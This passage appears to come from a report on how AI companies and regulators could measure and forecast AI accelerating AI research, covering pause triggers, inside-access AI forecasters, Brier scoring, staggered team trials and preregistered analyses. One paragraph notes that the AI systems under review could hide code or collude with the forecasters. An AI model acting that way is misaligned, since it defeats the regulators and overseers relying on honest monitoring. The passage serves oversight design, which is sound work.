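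Even honestly reported figures may give a late warning, because many of them measure automation that has already happened. They can also change little while the pace of research changes a lot. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90 percent of research work instantly, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 95 percent it would go 20 times as fast.

### A forecast with every new model

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) proposes adding forecasts and consequences to the measurements. Companies would measure their software progress every two months, counting every improvement that doesn't come from more compute, such as better algorithms, better data and better tools for the model to use.

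Davidson had presented an earlier version at Anthropic in September 2023, in a talk titled *AI accelerating AI progress*. Before deploying a new model, the company would look at how fast its software had been improving and whether each earlier deployment had sped this up. It would then test the model on difficult research tasks, give it to a few employees, and use randomised trials and surveys to measure how much more they got done. Finally, it would combine this evidence into one forecast of how much the model would accelerate software progress once everyone had it.

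In the 2025 version, a company should treat AI that could triple the pace of software progress as very dangerous. An early warning comes if the company makes three years of progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. For example, if the compute needed for a given capability halved every year in 2020–23, it would have to fall eightfold in 18 months to trigger this warning. A second warning comes if AI passes a test of, say, ten research tasks, which should be easy enough that any AI able to triple the pace would pass. After either warning, the company should pause development unless it has strong protections in place, including outside approval of major decisions and security that can withstand attacks by a state.

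Using an 18-month period makes a false alarm from a lucky streak less likely, but it delays the warning. METR's overall multiplier of 1.9 implies that software progress is about 2.35 times as fast as before, if software accounts for two thirds of progress and compute grows at its old rate. After a sudden jump to that pace, about 13 months would pass before an 18-month period contained three years of progress. Davidson allows a shorter test, one year of progress in six months, if AI is highly likely to be the cause. After the same jump, that test would give a warning in about four and a half months.

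The test that applies therefore depends on what caused the acceleration. Davidson expected the cause to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab", but Anthropic's staff disagreed about it when METR asked them. This makes the trials and surveys more important than he seems to have expected. He also recommends that, after three years of progress in 18 months, the company pause at least temporarily while it investigates. This removes some of the incentive to blame the speedup on something else.

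Davidson also proposes that companies state how fast they could safely improve their AI and promise not to go faster. The limit would reassure competitors, who might otherwise rush for fear that someone else was about to pull ahead. But a company could exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less careful rival, or write a new policy with a higher one. Both exceptions are understandable, but together they would let a determined company go almost as fast as it liked. It could also choose capability tests on which its progress looked slow.

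The measurements would take researchers' time and some extra training runs, a small burden compared with a pause. Davidson calls the proposal a rough research note and is not confident in its details. The forecast made before deployment is its most useful part for checking estimates, because the company could compare it with the measured pace a few months later.

### Outside forecasters with inside access

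A company that forecasts its own acceleration may favor a convenient answer, and outsiders may know too little to forecast it well. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using AI forecasters that work for a government agency or its contractor. They would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier company. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters, or of recursive self-improvement, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead.

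A high enough forecast probability of disaster would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. The company could resume once that probability, assuming it resumed, had stayed low for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the exact threshold for later work, but he thinks a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action.

Disasters are too rare to test the forecasters' accuracy, so the forecasters would also predict more frequent events, such as release dates and the scores of unreleased models. Abaluck wants evidence that inside information helps them beat superforecasters and prediction markets on such questions. In June, the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters, so he would add periodic forecasts from people until AI catches up.

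Building the system would be expensive and politically difficult. The forecasters would have to run in secure facilities without outgoing network access, because OpenAI is very unlikely to let a model made by Anthropic send OpenAI's code elsewhere. They would release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator.

Companies could respond by hiding information or writing less of it down, and the AI systems under review could hide code or collude with the forecasters. Abaluck proposes audits, penalties for concealment (up to criminal liability), and a mix of forecasting models that the companies can't identify. The mix makes collusion harder, but it doesn't make the forecasters' errors independent, since most AI models learn from much of the same text.

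The trigger also makes it harder to check the forecasts that matter most. Suppose a pause follows any forecast above 10 percent. If a forecaster says 30 percent, the company pauses and nobody learns what would have happened without the pause. The agency would have outcomes mainly for forecasts below 10 percent, and good accuracy there wouldn't show whether the higher forecasts were accurate.

Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how much each possible action would change the risk, but his forecasts don't provide this. An acceleration estimate needs that kind of comparison. The agency could ask the forecasters the same question for two release dates, which would take little extra work once they had access. But it would still need a way to check the difference between the answers for the two dates.

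### Scoring forecasts

Abaluck's template for a scorable question specifies the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the region and the role the model must have played. The last item can reintroduce the counterfactual. To decide whether a rival shipped early because of a launch, someone must judge what the rival would have done without the launch. It is much easier to check whether the rival shipped by 31 August.

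The usual score for such questions is the Brier score. For a forecast probability *p*, it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 70, 20 and 60 percent, and only the first happens. Her scores are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, for an average of 0.163. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

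The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, she expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. At a true belief of 60 percent, reporting 60 gives an expected score of 0.24, while exaggerating to 90 gives 0.33. If the organiser used the plain distance between *p* and *o* instead, she would expect 0.48 for an honest answer and 0.40 for claiming certainty. That rule would reward her for overstating her confidence.

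Telling good forecasters from mediocre ones takes many questions. About 50 independent questions would usually expose someone who is certain of events that happen 60 percent of the time, but it would take about 750 to expose someone who gives those events a 70 percent chance.

Scoring forecasts can identify people who forecast well in general, but it can't confirm their estimates of acceleration unless the company sometimes chooses release dates at random. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60 percent chance that a rival will match a model by the end of the year if the company releases it in March. For a September release, one gives a 50 percent chance and the other gives 5 percent. They disagree greatly about the effect of waiting, but if the company releases in March, they get identical scores.

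Anthropic has already shared forecasts of a future model's metrics with METR, according to METR's list of the data it received, which Mowshowitz quotes. If Anthropic gave such forecasts to a reviewer before it knew the results, the reviewer could later publish how accurate they were without revealing the metrics.

### Giving some teams a model first

To measure the effect of internal deployment, a company can give a new model to a random half of its research teams first and to the rest later, perhaps after 60 days. Because the teams are chosen at random, the difference in output between the two groups during the wait estimates what the new model adds.

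Other companies have tried this with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Among 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

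The manufacturer staggered access by team, but everyone had it within about six weeks. That left little time to compare teams with and without access, so even with 3,054 developers the estimate was very imprecise, a gain of 54 percent with an interval from about −30 to 138 percent. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders five months later led many more to sign up, but the control group soon began asking for access, and Microsoft ended the trial. Staff at an AI company would probably adopt a new model faster, and those without it would probably complain sooner.

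The waiting teams may also benefit from the model indirectly. Suppose the model makes early teams 1.5 times as productive, and waiting teams become 1.1 times as productive because they use the early teams' code. The measured effect would be 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36, which is lower than the true effect of 1.5.

Competition for compute causes the opposite error, overstating the model's effect. Suppose the early teams and the waiting teams each normally run 100 experiments a month, and the early teams use the new model to prepare more. If they run 120 by taking compute from the waiting teams, who then run only 80, the early teams seem 1.5 times as productive, even though the company still runs 200 experiments in total.

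A company can reduce both problems by keeping teams that share code in the same group and giving every team a fixed amount of compute. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. They conclude that standard precautions against interference between groups are inadequate for such trials. They also consider possible changes to the model during the study a problem specific to AI. One remedy they list is keeping the model version fixed, which a company could easily do with its own model.

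Assigning whole teams also prevents people from keeping their most AI-friendly tasks out of the trial, a problem that distorted METR's second trial. METR (2026) notes that randomising by person instead of by task makes an effect harder to detect. Randomising by team makes it harder still, because there are fewer teams than people. If team output over 60 days has a standard deviation of 40 percent, a company needs about 40 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent gain. Few AI companies have that many comparable research teams, but several companies could pool their results.

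A waiting period before internal use would make a randomized comparison easier to arrange. Anthropic's wait gives safety researchers a new model 14 days before capabilities researchers, but the two groups do different work, so a gap between them would be hard to interpret. It would be better to let a random half of capabilities teams start on day 15 and the rest on day 45. This would keep the promised minimum wait and show how much a new model adds over the previous one, which heavily affects the results of waiting-period simulations.

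Teams might work harder during the trial to look good, or work slowly to get it cancelled. The company could also choose an outcome measure that AI inflates, such as lines of code. Independent reviewers could reduce that problem by judging a random sample of finished work without knowing which group it came from.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The multipliers for Anthropic varied widely with the break date and other choices that analysts made after seeing the scores. A company can limit such choices by writing down its analysis plan before it has the data. For a capability trend, the company would specify the index, which models to include, the baseline period and the break date. It would also say what to do if a benchmark saturates or a release is delayed.

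The Copilot study shows how much analysis choices can change an estimate. Cui and colleagues registered the study only after the trials had run. Their main estimate, a 26 percent gain in completed tasks, uses the random assignment, while a simpler comparison of developers before and after they adopted Copilot gives 6 percent. They also left out a second trial at Accenture, which the company had abandoned after a layoff affected 42 percent of participants. That trial's estimate was a 39 percent fall in completed tasks, though it was very imprecise, and including it lowers the overall gain to 21 percent. Cui and colleagues report all of these results and have good reasons for their choices. But without an analysis plan registered in advance, a less open analyst could have picked any of these results after seeing the data.

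Choosing the break date in advance also makes the test more powerful. Andrews's threshold for a significant break is less than half as high when the analyst doesn't search for the date, so a company can establish the same break with less than half as much data. The natural choice is the date when researchers first get the new model, perhaps plus a set delay for them to learn to use it.

A plan can include a rule for choosing between trends instead of naming one. Epoch AI used a statistical criterion that adds a single break to the trend only if the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. It also constrained two of its curves so that they could bend only upwards, which suits a study of whether progress has accelerated. But a company testing the effect of a deployment should allow for a slowdown too, because otherwise noise can push its estimate in only one direction.

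Writing a plan in advance takes almost no effort, but the plan may turn out to suit the data badly. If it does, the company should be free to depart from it, as long as it publishes the planned result next to the new one. The main way to cheat is to write several plans and later reveal the most convenient one. To prevent this, the company could deposit its plan with an outside reviewer, who would confirm the date and that the company had written only one plan.

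### Combining methods with different errors

The usual way to combine estimates from methods with independent errors is to weight each estimate by one over the square of its standard error, as Cui and colleagues did for the three companies. Microsoft's result, with a standard error of 12.9 points, got 64 percent of the weight, and Accenture's, with 18.7, got 30 percent. The manufacturer's result, with 42.6, got 6 percent, so its high value hardly affected the combined estimate. The combined standard error is 10.3 points, smaller than any of the three.

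Comparing methods is a useful check only if they don't share a mistake. The economic models that Kwa (2026) applied to Anthropic's code output all gave an uplift above 2, but they assume that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If that is wrong, every result is too high, and averaging more models would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

A simple safeguard is to list what each method assumes and group the methods that share an important assumption. Suppose three analyses of the same benchmark index give multipliers of 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1, and a separate measurement of compute efficiency implies 1.3. A plain average is 1.75, but it puts three quarters of the weight on one set of benchmark scores. Averaging the three benchmark analyses first gives 1.9, and averaging that with 1.3 gives 1.6. Neither average is obviously right, and the gap between 1.9 and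 1.3 matters more than either. The gap may mean the newest models are overfitted to benchmarks, which a company could check with fresh tests.

When two methods have opposite biases, their results can be more useful as upper and lower bounds than as an average. Trials like METR's second one probably underestimate uplift, and staff surveys probably overestimate it. If a company used both methods with the same people and model, and got 1.3 from the trial and 2 from the survey, the true uplift would probably lie in between. An average of 1.65 would be more precise than either method justifies.

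### A worked plan for one release

The company and all the numbers in the following plan are invented for illustration. A company has trained a new model, M. It could release M to the public and to its own researchers on 1 March, or hold it back from both until 1 September. The question is how many months earlier any developer will fully automate AI research if the company chooses March.

Nobody can answer that within six months, so the plan uses three indicators, each with a definite answer by 31 August:

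1. At least one of three named rivals releases a model that matches M's launch score on a private test.
2. The compute that the company needs to reach a fixed score falls by at least half from its level on 1 March. If the requirement normally halves every year, this would mean twice the normal pace.
3. Over the first 60 days, teams with M complete at least 1.25 times as many research tasks as teams without it.

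For the third indicator, the company gives M to 40 of its 80 research teams, chosen by lottery, and the other 40 wait 60 days. All teams list their tasks before the lottery and get fixed amounts of compute. If M makes teams 1.25 times as productive, making half of them wait lowers the company's research output by 10 percent for 60 days, a loss equal to six days of work.

The company recruits 12 forecasters: four employees, four outside AI forecasters and four people who invest in AI or buy chips. They see M's test results under a confidentiality agreement and answer in the last week of February, just before the decision. For each of the first two indicators, they give one probability assuming a lottery had chosen a March release and another assuming it had chosen September. The third indicator has no September version, because no team would have M before then.

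An outside reviewer receives the forecasts and the analysis plan before the decision and scores the forecasts on 15 September. Suppose the company releases M in March, the panel's median probabilities for three events in that case are 55, 40 and 50 percent, and only the first and third happen. The Brier scores are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.25, an average of 0.20. Three questions provide almost no evidence of the panel's skill, but a company that asked three questions about each of four launches a year would have nearly 50 after four years.

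| Information | Public before the release | Public after scoring | Outside reviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, indicators and scoring date | Yes | Yes | |
| Analysis plan and baseline | Yes, except confidential details | Yes, with any departures from it | Confidential details |
| Forecasters | Number and backgrounds | All probabilities and scores, without names | Names and written reasons |
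| Research teams | Number in each group | Difference in output, with its interval | Task lists and compute records |
| Training efficiency | | Whether the requirement halved | The actual measurements |

Suppose early teams complete 1.25 times as many tasks. With 40 teams in each group and the variation assumed earlier, the 95 percent interval is about 1.07 to 1.43. Because every team has the same compute, the comparison measures research output directly, so the company doesn't need the very uncertain step of converting labour uplift into research output. If software accounts for two thirds of progress and finished tasks are a fair measure of it, six months of full use would give the company about one extra month of progress, with a range of 0.3 to 1.7 months. The milestone would arrive earlier by the same amount only if the company would reach it first with or without the extra month.

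The effect on rivals would remain much less certain. Suppose the panel gives a rival a 55 percent chance of matching M by 31 August if M is released in March, and a 45 percent chance if it is released in September. If M is released in March, the reviewer can check the first number against what happens, but can't observe whether the second should have been 45 percent or 20 percent.
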